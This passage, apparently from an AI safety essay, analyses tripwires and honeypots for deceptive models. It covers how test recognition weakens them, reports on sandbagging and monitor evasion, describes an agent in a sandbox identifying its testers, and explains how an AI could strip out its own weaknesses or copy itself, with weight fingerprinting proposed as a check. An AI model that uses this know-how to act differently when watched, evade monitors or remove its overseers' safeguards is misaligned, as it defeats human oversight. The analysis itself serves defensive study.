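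Tripwires rely on a different weakness, an AI's difficulty telling a test from real use. This weakness appears to be fading as models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so developers might miss dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had.

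GPT-6 Astra already recognised many tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found signs of this in 41.1% of samples when the model was set to reason at length. The true share may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

The earlier honeypot example, which began with a 10% suspicion of deception, can show what this would cost an overseer. Suppose that an honest system still takes the bait 1% of the time, but that a deceptive one now recognises 41.1% of honeypots and never touches those. Instead of taking the bait half the time, the deceptive system takes it 0.5 × (1 − 0.411) ≈ 29% of the time. If a system leaves the bait alone, the chance that it is deceptive falls to

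(0.1 × 0.71) / (0.1 × 0.71 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 7%

The figure was 5% with no recognition and would be 9.6% with 90% recognition. Apollo's tests differed from this imaginary one, so the 7% is only a rough illustration. It suggests that a tripwire can still be useful when a model recognises a large minority of tests, but not when it recognises nearly all of them.

An overseer needs to know how often a model suspects a test during real tasks, as well as how often it recognises actual tests. A deceptive model that suspected a test 41% of the time in both settings could not tell which tasks were real, and might behave well out of caution. If it instead suspected a test in 41% of tests and 1% of real tasks, it would know when it was probably safe to misbehave. Without both rates, developers could not tell whether this weakness was disappearing or the model was just becoming more suspicious.

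Recognising a test also doesn't prove that a model is trying to deceive anyone. In 2025, UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately doing badly. It found no model that wrote of intending to, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The search relied on what models wrote. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

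Test builders can accidentally leave clues. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute and one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of AISI's research history. An agent that can do this could also learn that it is working for people who set tests. Overseers can remove the clues they find, but a more capable model is likely to notice smaller ones.

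### How a weakness disappears

A developer may patch a weakness, training may remove it by accident, or the AI may remove it. The evidence is very uneven.

There is plenty of evidence that developers patch weaknesses. Anthropic disabled its refusal string, KataGo's developer stopped the original attacker, and OpenAI repaired the jailbreaks that AISI reported. OpenAI also uses automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks so it can block them. AISI probably knows of more weaknesses in leading models than almost any other public body, and it reports them to the developers to fix. To keep one for emergencies, it would have to leave the public exposed to it or persuade the developer to preserve it in a separate copy of the model.

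Patches often remove one attack and leave similar ones, as happened with the ring attacks on KataGo. Some flaws are also hard to separate from useful abilities. In June 2026, during a dispute over a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Willison (2026) quoted an argument that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. On that view, Anthropic couldn't block them without making the model worse at repairing software. Such a weakness may last as long as customers want the ability, but criminals know that too, so overseers can't count on keeping it secret.

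There is less evidence that weaknesses disappear by accident, but it is fairly direct. The early attack on KataGo stopped working on later versions before anyone had trained KataGo to resist it. The later attack worked badly on the early version, so ordinary training seems to have removed one weakness and introduced another. Training on code also weakened some planted triggers in language models. Systems can also become more vulnerable by accident. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become easier to jailbreak and had to adjust what the models refused.

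An overseer who relies on one particular weakness should therefore expect it to disappear eventually. As a hypothetical example, if each new version had a 20% chance of removing the weakness, the chance that it lasted through ten versions would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

There is no well-documented case of an AI that found one of its own weaknesses and removed it against its overseers' wishes. The closest is probably the Wikipedia agent's open proposal to filter out the refusal string, but its operator had written that filter. The case suggests that an AI might not need to retrain itself to remove a weakness. If the weakness depends on a known piece of text, an AI that can edit its own software can delete the text before it reaches the model. A broad flaw like KataGo's would be much harder to filter out because the attack can take many forms.

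To retrain itself, an AI would need its own weights, enough computing power and enough skill at AI research. Developers guard at least some of these, but models are getting better at AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Getting computing power without permission would be another obstacle. In 2025, UK AISI tested the skills a model would need to copy itself. The best models did fairly well at obtaining money and computing power in simplified tasks, but they struggled to install themselves on the new computers and keep their access.

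Overseers can check for this kind of removal more easily than they can prevent it. A released model's weights normally stay the same until the developer updates them, so the developer can save a fingerprint of the weights and the surrounding software and regularly compare it with a fingerprint of the running system. If the two differ and nobody authorised an update, the overseers should stop the system at once, whether or not their weakness still works. They can check and stop only the copies they can still reach.
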